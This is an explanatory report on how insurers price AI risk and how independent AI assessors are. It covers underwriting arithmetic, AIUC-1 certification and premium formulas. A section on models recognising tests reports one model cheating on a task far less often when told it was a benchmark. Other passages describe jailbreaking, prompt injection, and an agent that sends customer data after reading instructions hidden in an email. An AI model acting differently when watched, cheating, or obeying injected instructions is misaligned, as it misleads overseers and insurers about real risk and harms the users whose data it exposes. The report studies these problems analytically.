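# How insurers price AI risks, and how independent the assessors are who inform them

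## How insurance works and why AI risk is hard to insure

AI insurance covers losses caused by artificial intelligence systems, such as when a chatbot misinforms a customer or a software agent deletes its owner's data. Some of this cover comes from new policies that name AI, but far more comes from older business policies written without AI in mind. Deciding whom to insure, at what price and on what terms is called underwriting. Underwriters have decades of claims to work from for fires and car crashes but few for AI, so they rely on people who examine an AI system or the firm running it and report on the risk. In this report, "assessor" means any of these people: auditors, evaluators, certifiers, red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and investigators of losses.

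A small Canadian case gives an idea of what an underwriter would have to know. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. According to the site's chatbot, passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy, on a web page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, asked for a partial refund and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

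To price that risk a month earlier, an insurer would have needed the number of conversations about fares, the share with a wrong answer, the share of misinformed customers who would go on to claim, and the cost of a claim. Suppose, for illustration, 200,000 conversations a year, one wrong answer in 1,000, one claim for every 20 wrong answers and C$800 a claim. That makes ten claims, costing C$8,000 a year. With one wrong answer in 50, the claims would cost C$160,000. The estimate depends almost entirely on the error rate, which Air Canada could have measured but an outsider could not. Even in the dispute, the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it ran. Writers on AI insurance often cite the case as an example of "hallucination", meaning a confident falsehood from generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or code). The decision does not establish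 that the chatbot was generative, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month.

### From expected loss to premium

The C$8,000 in the example is an expected loss, which is the average amount an insurer expects to pay in claims. It is roughly how often losses happen multiplied by the average cost of each. The premium, or price of the policy, has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's running costs, and a margin for profit and for the chance that the estimate is wrong.

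Insurance works because many uncertain losses add up to a fairly predictable total. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss, each firm's expected annual loss is $1,000. Budgeting that amount doesn't help a single firm, which will lose nothing in most years and $100,000 in a bad one. An insurer that pools all 1,000 risks expects ten losses a year, or $1 million, and if the losses are independent, it will see between four and sixteen in about 19 years out of 20. The uncertainty per firm shrinks with the square root of the number of firms, but only while the losses are independent. One flaw in an AI model that all the firms use could cause 1,000 losses at once.

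The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer pays $50,000 of a $60,000 loss and $1 million of a $3 million loss. It would pay nothing toward the C$812 that Air Canada owed Moffatt, which is below the deductible. An insurer of Air Canada would have worried instead about the same wrong answer reaching 5,000 passengers.

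Pricing gets harder when applicants differ in ways the insurer cannot see. Suppose half of the 1,000 firms test their AI carefully and have a 1% chance of the $100,000 loss, while the other half do not and have a 5% chance. Their expected losses are $1,000 and $5,000, so an insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge everyone at least the average, $3,000. Many careful firms will decide that this is too much and leave, which raises the average risk of those who stay and forces the insurer to raise the price towards $5,000. This is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest applicants to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart. Moral hazard arises after the sale, when an insured firm has less reason to prevent losses. For example, a firm that pays someone $40,000 a year to review its chatbot's answers may drop the reviewer once an insurer bears the cost of mistakes.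 A deductible helps a little because the firm still pays part of each loss.

### Who pays whom

A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, makes a general AI model that other firms build on. A deployer uses an AI system in its own business or offers it to customers, and pays the provider fees, sometimes through a software developer. If the system harms someone, the deployer can recover little from the provider. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the preceding twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. (The paper recommends government-licensed AI verifiers, and its sponsor, Fathom, promotes them.) Under OpenAI's cap, a deployer that pays $60,000 a year in fees and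 loses a $2 million lawsuit can recover at most $60,000. The main exception is intellectual property claims, against which the large providers indemnify customers.

A deployer that wants insurance usually goes to a broker such as Aon, which finds insurers and typically earns a commission out of the premium. The seller may be an insurer or a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that designs, prices and sells policies while insurers carry most or all of the risk. Armilla, a specialist in AI cover, is an MGA whose policies are backed by the Lloyd's of London syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital. The MGA keeps a commission and passes the rest of the premium to the insurers. They pay part of it to reinsurers, which insure them by taking on a share of the claims. Model providers also buy cover. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover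 through Aon.

Who pays the assessor affects how far anyone else should trust the findings. Sometimes the applicant pays for the assessment and sometimes the insurer does. The company selling the coverage may also do the assessing itself. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports that Armilla assesses the quality of AI models and has also sold performance warranties on them since late 2023.

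Insurers have not priced much of the risk that moves along this chain. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a policy written for something else can end up covering an AI loss. An invented legal citation, for example, looks like professional negligence, and a faked video of an executive looks like crime. Coverage under a policy that never mentions AI is called silent, while affirmative coverage names AI losses and charges for them. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that "the vast majority" of the risk from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) falls under silent coverage, where nobody has priced it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells affirmative coverage and gains if insurers come to fear the silent kind. But the reinsurance broker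 Lockton Re reached much the same view of general liability insurers in February 2026, writing that they "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks" (quoted by CSIS).

### Berliner's criteria and generative AI

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance and reinsurance companies, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. Its report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), rates each criterion green, yellow or red, where red means a "violation of insurability under traditional insurance models". It rates three of the nine red, as the table shows.

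| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Jia and colleagues on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses strike by chance, in a pattern the insurer can identify | Without systematic validation of outputs, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst case stays within the insurer's means | Red. Faulty generated code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
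| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Red. Misinformation and regulatory fines can make single incidents very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses occur to support an estimate | Data are scarce now, but sufficient frequency is likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The applicant does not know far more than the insurer | Red. Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how firms manage them |
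| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover the costs and buyers can afford them | Uncertainty adds to the price, which smaller firms may be unable to pay |
| Acceptable limits | Buyers find the limits high enough | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits with social values | Cover for harmful or biased content may meet objections |
| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with settled law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

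The CSIS paper gives two versions of this verdict. Its key judgments list the three failures as maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, but its later discussion replaces loss frequency with average loss. The later version is right, since Jia and colleagues name average loss amounts, not loss frequency, in their own summary. If the problem were that losses are too rare to count, insurers could wait for more of them, but waiting would not reduce a high average loss.

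Jia and colleagues call their ratings "inherently subjective" and offer them as a basis for discussion. They had no body of claims from which to calculate an average loss, so the red mark for average loss is a judgment about what incidents might cost. CSIS tries to support that judgment with real figures, which range from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and include a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup and a $110 million defamation claim against Google. It treats them all as one failure, a system confidently generating false content. But criminals used AI to deceive Arup, Anthropic's case concerned copyright, and the Google figure is a demand rather than a loss. The spread is good evidence that "AI loss" is too broad a category to price, but weaker evidence that any particular kind of AI loss can't be priced. Jia and colleagues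 think older, narrower AI that sorts or predicts remains "relatively insurable", and the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of such models since 2018.

The same report includes a survey that the AI insurance trade constantly quotes. In February 2025 the Association polled 600 people with a say in their firm's insurance, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Everyone in the sample already used generative AI at work and had bought or renewed insurance within three years, so the 90% figure does not represent businesses in general. Respondents also did not have to pay the higher premiums they said they would accept, and the report calls their stated willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advises caution. The more important result may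 be that over 60% of medium-to-large firms believed their existing policies already covered generative AI. Many of them are therefore relying on silent coverage, which may not hold up in a claim.

Firms that used generative AI most, or had suffered severe failures with it, wanted cover most. Jia and colleagues read this as a sign of possible adverse selection, but it is not proof, because heavy users of anything want more insurance for it. An insurer that can see heavy use can charge for it, so the pattern is a problem only when the insurer cannot see that use.

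### The case against pessimism

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability silently, and that only small amounts of affirmative cover are on sale now. Cyber insurance began the same way and has since become a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. They would also divide AI liability into categories, with bodily injury and property damage as one, so that how insurers treat that category need not determine how they treat defamation or copyright. This fits the objection to CSIS's list of losses.

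The first part of the argument has weakened since Abraham and Sharkey posted the essay on 4 November 2025. Standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. The comparison with cyber insurance still holds, because insurers also excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies before selling separate cover for them. But it is less useful for predicting how quickly AI cover will grow or how large it will get. According to CSIS, the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. The highest limits on specialist AI policies are now $25 million to $50 million per policyholder.

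Trout and colleagues doubt that AI insurance can develop as cyber insurance did. Insurers normally start with narrow cover and widen it as claims data accumulate, but the length of task that AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so last year's claims come from systems that firms have already replaced. Yet they too expect affirmative cover in the billions by 2030, if insurers cooperate. They disagree with Abraham and Sharkey about whether the market can reach that size through ordinary experience or needs new arrangements for examining AI systems. A company that sells cover together with such examinations has an obvious stake in the view that they are needed. The history of cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that view. CSIS, which also favours new arrangements, concedes that the cyber market matured without any system for verifying what policyholders claimed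 about their security.

### What the insurer cannot see

Insurers may have less information when the risk comes from AI. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in a contribution to the Geneva Association's report that an underwriter can often judge a firm's cyber risk from public data, whereas AI sits inside the company and leaves little for an outsider to inspect. The systems also change after the policy starts, which makes it hard to decide when to examine them. According to CSIS, insurers do not see which models a client runs and for what purposes, how it governs them, or whether the controls it claims to have exist. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and reported that their answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases", and that underwriters collected little information on clients' use of AI.

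Trout and colleagues compare two other surveys. Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The questions and respondents differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that underwriters are guessing how well policyholders manage AI risk, and overestimating it.

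In the textbook version of this problem, the applicant knows its own risk and doesn't disclose it, but with AI the applicant may not know the risk either. Eling, Jia and Wang note in *Insights*, an article for actuaries on the same survey, that many respondents admitted to a poor internal understanding of generative AI risks. Applicants cannot report an error rate on a questionnaire if nobody has measured it. An assessor can measure it without understanding how the model works internally. Frank Schmid of the reinsurer Gen Re suggests judging an AI application by how well its outputs perform.

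The earlier example shows roughly what that measurement is worth. Of the 1,000 firms, 500 had an expected loss of $1,000 and 500 of $5,000, and an insurer that could not tell them apart charged them all $3,000. If an assessor sorts them perfectly, the insurer can charge each group its own expected loss. A careful firm then saves $2,000 a year, so it would pay for any assessment that costs less than that. If the assessor is lenient and also passes half of the careless firms, the group that passes holds 750 firms with an average expected loss of about $2,333. An insurer that charges this average makes the careful firms pay more than twice their own expected loss, while one that trusts the certificates and charges $1,000 loses about $1,333 a year on the average policy in the group.

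## How insurers have AI systems assessed

The cheapest way to assess an AI system is to ask the firm that runs it. Testing the system costs more and needs the firm's cooperation, but it gives the underwriter a result closer to an error rate. Several methods lie between these two, which differ in what the assessor needs and what the underwriter receives.

### From questionnaires to fault injection

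A questionnaire collects what the applicant knows, or believes, about its own system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes one for cloud services in which firms answer yes, no or not applicable and can justify each answer. Its public registry includes the answers of ElevenLabs, a company whose AI voice agents handle phone calls for businesses. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest underwriters ask whether the system deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people supervise it. They also suggest asking who manages AI risk and whether that person can explain basic precautions such as the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and sending messages or making significant changes. An agent with all three could read a stranger's email, follow an instruction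 hidden in it and send customer records to the attacker. Honest answers are enough to reveal that combination, but applicants often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and an annual form soon goes out of date.

In a governance audit, an auditor checks such answers against documents and records. The auditor might ask for a log of past incidents, a plan for handling future ones, and proof that the firm can restore an earlier version of its system. The audit produces a report and sometimes a certificate that the firm meets a standard. An underwriter learns who is responsible for the system and whether the firm would probably notice and contain a failure, but not how often the system fails. In cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented security certificate can also give the insurer grounds to dispute a claim.

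A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many AI models to compare their scores. It helps insurers sort applicants roughly and follow trends, but it is much less useful for pricing one firm's chatbot. According to Global Reinsurance, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in 2026 that benchmarks increasingly influence how developers build models, which inflates the scores. A model can also score well and still hallucinate. A benchmark usually tests only the model, while the insurer covers the system a firm has built on it. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) argues that testing the model alone cannot show whether a firm controls its system properly. AIUC sells tests of whole systems, but its point is sound, because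 a model that only summarises documents for one firm may issue refunds for another.

A performance evaluation tests the system as the firm has deployed it, on the kind of work it will do. The assessor needs access to the system, a sample of realistic tasks and the right answers, and gets a failure rate for each kind of task. An assessor could have asked Air Canada's chatbot 1,000 typical questions about fares and compared its replies with the airline's policy. The size of the sample limits what an underwriter learns. If the chatbot had answered all 1,000 correctly, the underwriter could have been 95% confident only that its error rate was below about three in 1,000, a rate that would cost C$24,000 a year in claims in the earlier example. So a perfect score would have ruled out an expected loss of C$160,000, but the expected loss could still have been C$8,000 or nearly three times as much.

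Red teams may write prompts that get a model to break its rules, which is called jailbreaking, or hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, which is called prompt injection. They need to keep trying, because a model that refuses at first will often comply by the tenth prompt. The red team reports which attacks worked and how much damage each could do. Underwriters learn more from the report about the size of a possible loss than about its frequency, since nobody knows how many real attackers will try.

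AIUC gives the example of an agent that can issue refunds. A tester tries to get unauthorised refunds out of it, while an auditor checks which payment tools it can use and what limits apply. If ordinary software that the agent cannot change caps refunds at $200 each and 50 a day, even an agent under an attacker's full control can pay out no more than $10,000 a day. An underwriter can rely on that figure without knowing how easily the model can be fooled.

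Fault injection, or chaos testing, suits systems in which several agents pass work to each other. The tester deliberately breaks one part, for instance by making one agent return invented data. The other agents may catch the error, stop and alert someone, or act on the false data. From this, an underwriter learns whether a small fault is likely to stay small. Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the technique for conventional software.

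### Four standards and how they treat hallucination

Assessors use standards to decide what to look for, and underwriters use them to compare applicants. Trout and colleagues compare four standards that apply to AI. Three of these authors work for AIUC, which develops one of the four, AIUC-1. They disclose this and say they relied only on the published text of each standard. Hallucination is a good test of how the standards differ, because it is a common failure and an insurer would want to know how often it happens.

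| Standard | Issuer and first release | What it contains on hallucination | Certification | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Organization for Standardization, 2023 | No mention. Firms must define and document how they verify and validate their systems | Yes | Probably every five years |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2023 | A supplement on generative AI names it ("confabulation") and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | No | Every few years |
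| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | A general control on checking outputs covers it but prescribes no particular safeguard | Yes | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, 2025 | Dedicated controls prescribe technical safeguards and outside testing | Yes | Quarterly |

Air Canada could have met the ISO requirement with a documented testing procedure that did not cover bereavement fares. The NIST framework would have given it good advice, but no outside body would have confirmed that the airline followed it. STAR for AI would have directed the airline to check the chatbot's outputs but left the method up to the airline. AIUC-1 is more specific, prescribing filters that compare an answer with its source and citations that users can follow. Citations would not have been enough, because the chatbot did link to the page that contradicted its answer, but a filter might have caught the contradiction.

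AIUC-1 also requires firms to have outside experts test for hallucination at least every three months. According to Trout and colleagues, AIUC-1 is the only one of the four standards that makes certification depend on test scores. The testing control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires a report on methods, findings and repairs but sets no maximum error rate. To price the risk, an underwriter therefore needs the test report as well as the certificate.

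The more general standards also have advantages. ISO 42001 applies to any kind of AI and rarely needs revising. Trout and colleagues expect that American courts are more likely to look to the NIST framework when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care, because they have used NIST's cybersecurity framework this way. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check for ISO 42001 as well as AIUC-1, since AIUC-1 covers an agent and ISO 42001 covers the management around it.

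### One AIUC-1 certification, step by step

On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs announced an insurance policy for its voice agents, which it had obtained through AIUC-1 certification. The most detailed accounts of the process come from two interested parties. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* is by Limebear, who writes for ElevenLabs' marketing. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) is by Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard.

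The applicant first decides which agent to certify. Schellman says firms with several agents typically start with the riskiest. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the applicant has wide freedom to choose which agent, tools and data the audit covers. An insurer has to check that the certified agent is the one it is insuring.

AIUC then reviews the applicant's policies, technical documents and safeguards against the standard, which has 51 requirements and 130 controls. 65 of the controls are mandatory, and the other 65 depend on what the agent does, so a voice agent faces tests specific to voice. The applicant adds whatever is missing, with AIUC's help. AIUC also tests the live system for hallucinations, data leaks, harmful outputs and unsafe tool use, and tries prompt injection.

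ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment", but does not say how many were failed. AIUC models its tests on past AI failures and designs them to cause trouble, so even a perfect result would not give a failure rate for ordinary calls. An insurer would need a separate performance evaluation for that. If that evaluation used 417 typical customer calls, about the average number of AIUC tests per category, and the agent handled them all correctly, its failure rate would probably be below 0.7%.

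Finally, an auditor examines the evidence. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, whereas Zeltser writes that the auditor collects evidence and writes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate. Both may be right if AIUC issues certificates based on the auditor's finding. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. A successful applicant receives a certificate, a marketing badge and a full report of the results. The report is the most useful of the three to an underwriter.

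The certificate lasts 12 months. All the controls are audited once a year, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and may also revise the standard quarterly. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

ElevenLabs says businesses have deployed more than three million agents on its platform. Each can have its own instructions, data and tools, so certifying the platform does not show how any one agent behaves. Customers can certify their own agents, and ElevenLabs says they start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Many firms could spare that much time, but such a short setup is less reassuring if the agent needed tests designed specifically for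 it.

### Whether findings predict losses

Underwriters are fairly confident that their clients manage AI well. In the Lloyd's Market Association survey, 45% of responses called clients' risk management adequate in most cases, 37% called it adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% called it inadequate. Trout and colleagues give the figure as "nearly half", which counts only the 45% and so understates underwriters' confidence.

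The survey's evidence was thin, because respondents could choose among 65 loss scenarios and no scenario drew more than 19 responses. On the scenario about faulty professional advice, a third of respondents did not know whether clients tested their AI adequately, yet only 11%, or at most two people, called the clients' risk management inadequate. Because the survey collected opinions, it cannot show whether assessments predict losses.

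Cyber insurance has a longer record. Trout and colleagues compare the loss ratios (claims and defence costs divided by premiums) of the 20 largest cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024, using figures from American insurance regulators. The quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios were consistently more than 20% below the market. During the surge in ransomware, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that careful underwriting and help with security reduce claims.

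The figures don't support that conclusion, because the quartiles are sorted by the loss ratios themselves, and some insurers will have lower ratios than others by luck. If 20 equally careful insurers had ratios that varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best five would still beat the worst five by nearly 50 points in an average year. A bad year for ransomware makes luck matter more and widens the gap. Loss ratios also fall when an insurer raises its prices, even if its clients suffer just as many attacks. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers stayed near the top every year, or if Trout and colleagues had first grouped insurers by how they assess clients. They name two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, that combine insurance with security services and report low ratios, but two successful firms are a small sample.

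Their other evidence is a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. This at least compares firms with and without insurers. But insured firms may differ in size or industry, and the comparison does not separate the effect of assessments from the effects of other things insurers do. Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security.

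Property insurance offers a precedent for turning assessments into scores. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies data and standard policy wording to American insurers, collects over 1,200 data points on how well a community adopts and enforces building codes. Insurers use the resulting grades to set prices. Trout and colleagues say insurers give discounts for better grades because the grading works, and cite an estimate that adopting current codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. The estimate supports adopting the codes but doesn't show whether communities with better grades have fewer claims.

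An insurer could test an assessment directly by recording each firm's result before its policy begins and counting its claims afterwards. In the earlier example, careful firms had a 1% annual chance of a loss and careless ones 5%. The insurer would need to follow about 280 firms of each kind for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the chances were 1% and 2%, it would need about 2,300 of each. It would also have to insure some applicants that failed the assessment, because otherwise it could not learn what their claims would have cost. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues list "which evaluation methods are most predictive" among the things insurers still have to learn from early audits. Until insurers have this evidence, they can reasonably use a measured error rate as an input to an estimate, but a certificate alone gives them little basis for estimating how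 much lower the claims will be.

### Changes after the test

Even an accurate test describes only the system that the assessor tested. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that many kinds of change should lead to a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions, new tools, higher transaction limits and a different group of customers. Some of these changes can matter more than the original result. If a firm has a chatbot certified for answering questions and then lets it issue refunds, the error rate may stay the same while the cost of an error rises sharply.

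AIUC recommends retesting only the parts of a system that a change affects, if the firm can show that the rest is untouched. But the insurer first has to hear about the change. With quarterly tests, a new version could run for almost three months before anyone outside the firm examines it. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers eventually get data directly from model providers. A provider can see which version a client uses and whether the client has switched off the content filters, so the insurer would not have to wait for the client to report a change.

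### Models that recognise a test

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could tell a test from real use. In a later test, reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an insurer that relies on the result will charge too little.

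There is some evidence that this happens. In a tentative experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. It did so in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. An underwriter who saw only Fable 5.2's 7% would underestimate its rate without that line by a factor of almost five.

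In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction when they studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Models often guess the purpose themselves, and those that most often stated a wrong guess had the largest gaps.

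An insurer using those evaluations would charge too much rather than too little. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other, but they do mean that an underwriter cannot apply one standard correction to every test score. The problem is probably worse for some losses than for others. Tests of hallucination may be more reliable than tests of whether an agent stays within its authority, because a model that recognises a test can obey a restriction it would otherwise ignore, but recognising the test does not help it state a fare policy it does not know.

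One remedy is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has started to do. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside assessors need access to a model's internal workings, because a model may recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument also applies to the assessors that insurers use. Most of these assessors work for deployers, which usually cannot grant such access to a model they rent.

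### Models that assessors cannot examine

Assessors sometimes cannot get access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model, because of its reported ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re describes such restricted models as a fourth category, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. In June, Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reported Gallagher Re's concern that insurers cannot price AI risk accurately when the most advanced models are closed to independent scrutiny. Pocock goes further in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, saying that a model that cannot be independently evaluated cannot be "meaningfully priced".

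That warning goes too far, because at least one outside body had examined Mythos. The AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of the model's hacking abilities in April, and Pocock cites it. A firm with access to a restricted model may also be able to let an assessor test the system it has built, if its agreement with the provider allows that. The warning is more convincing for insurers whose clients do not use the model but could be harmed by it. A cyber insurer needs to know how much easier such a model makes an attack, but it has no client whose system it could test to find out. Pocock expects insurers without independent access to add a charge for uncertainty, which would raise the price for careful and careless firms alike.

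## How an assessment becomes a premium

An underwriter who has an assessor's report still has to turn it into a price. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues set out the calculation as a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The expected loss is severity times probability times exposure. System specification, sector and accumulation loading adjust it up or down, and the division adds the insurer's profit. Trout and colleagues give no numbers for these terms, so the table uses an invented firm whose customer-service agent handles 200,000 conversations a year.

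| Term | What it measures | Example | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How much the firm uses the system | 200,000 conversations | |
| Probability | How often use leads to a costly error | 1 in 10,000 | 20 errors a year |
| Severity | Average cost of an error | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| System specification | Design and safeguards | 0.8 | $80,000 |
| Sector | The business in which the system works | 1.2 | $96,000 |
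| Accumulation loading | The chance that one cause hits many policyholders at once | 1.25 | $120,000 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's share of the premium | 20% | $150,000 |

Dividing $120,000 by 0.8 gives a premium of $150,000, of which $30,000, or a fifth, is profit. Adding 20% to $120,000 would give a profit of $24,000, or a sixth of the premium.

### Where the numbers come from

To estimate severity, insurers can use their own records of AI incidents, since public databases rarely give a cost in dollars. Where records are scarce, an underwriter can use claims in which people made the same mistake. For instance, a firm faces much the same lawsuit whether its chatbot or its employee reproduces copyrighted text. Red teams help estimate the worst case, which an average hides. Twenty errors at $5,000 cost as much as nineteen at $1,000 and one at $81,000, but the single large loss makes an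 insurer's results much less predictable. If the firm pays a deductible of $1,000 on every claim, the insurer's average cost falls to $4,000 and the premium to $120,000.

Probability comes from performance evaluations, at least until there are enough claims. Trout and colleagues see two advantages in this. An evaluation describes one firm's system, whereas claims data describe an industry average, and it describes the current version rather than last year's. Both advantages depend on the test resembling real use. (Trout's employer sells such tests.)

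Insurers usually estimate exposure from a firm's size or revenue. That works badly for AI because one firm may use it occasionally to summarise internal documents while another of the same size runs agents for all its customers. Trout and colleagues would rather measure actual use, for example from the model provider's records, much as some car insurers use devices that record driving. The Edinburgh Futures Institute also proposes usage-based premiums for AI. In the example, an insurer that priced the policy for 200,000 conversations would collect half the premium it needs if traffic doubled.

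The system specification covers features that affect risk in ways nobody can measure exactly. Trout and colleagues cite defences against prompt injection. Some defences keep an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads, so that text in a stranger's email cannot change what the agent does. Others try to recognise malicious text and sometimes miss it. An underwriter should charge less for the first kind, which is more reliable, but may count the benefit twice. If the assessor measured the error rate with the defence switched on, that rate already includes some of the benefit. The 0.8 in the example is justified only if the safeguards prevent losses that the test could not have shown, such as losses from attacks. Otherwise the factor should be 1 and the premium $187,500.

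The sector factor can also double-count. Trout and colleagues reasonably expect an agent in financial services to cause larger losses than the same agent managing a shop's stock. But if the $5,000 already comes from claims against banks, multiplying it by 1.2 because the client is a bank charges for the sector's higher losses twice. Accumulation loading is the least certain term, and Trout and colleagues think the underlying risk is low for now, or manageable through exclusions.

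The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses. In the example, $120,000 of the premium covers losses and $30,000 is profit, which leaves nothing for staff, brokers' commissions or the assessment itself. If these expenses take up 30% of the premium, the insurer has to divide by 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the premium rises to $240,000. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how insurance affects firms' adoption of AI, calculates premiums by combining expected loss, a charge for unusually bad losses and a charge for expenses. Its pricing multiplier of 2.95, which is assumed rather than taken from market prices, also has to cover the cost of capital.

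Cyber insurers have had to use similar formulas with little data. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined more than 180 filings that insurers had made with American state regulators between 2007 and 2017. (Romanosky is also one of Trout's co-authors.) One insurer charged small businesses a flat rate, whatever their security was like. It assumed a 0.20% annual chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It then divided by 0.65 to include a "profit load" of 35%, which presumably had to cover expenses too, and arrived at a premium of $153.

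Other cyber insurers started from a base rate and multiplied it by a series of factors. In one schedule, a firm with assets of up to $100 million had a base rate of $5,000, and raising its limit from $1 million to $10 million multiplied that by 4.786. Industry factors ranged from 0.85 for advertising firms to 1.20 for healthcare. Such precise figures can still be guesses. One insurer had developed its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors", which Romanosky and colleagues translate as "We're using someone else's guess." An AI underwriter who chose factors of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.25 today would also be relying mostly on judgment. An assessor can at least measure the error rate, although not always well.

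### Errors in the error rate

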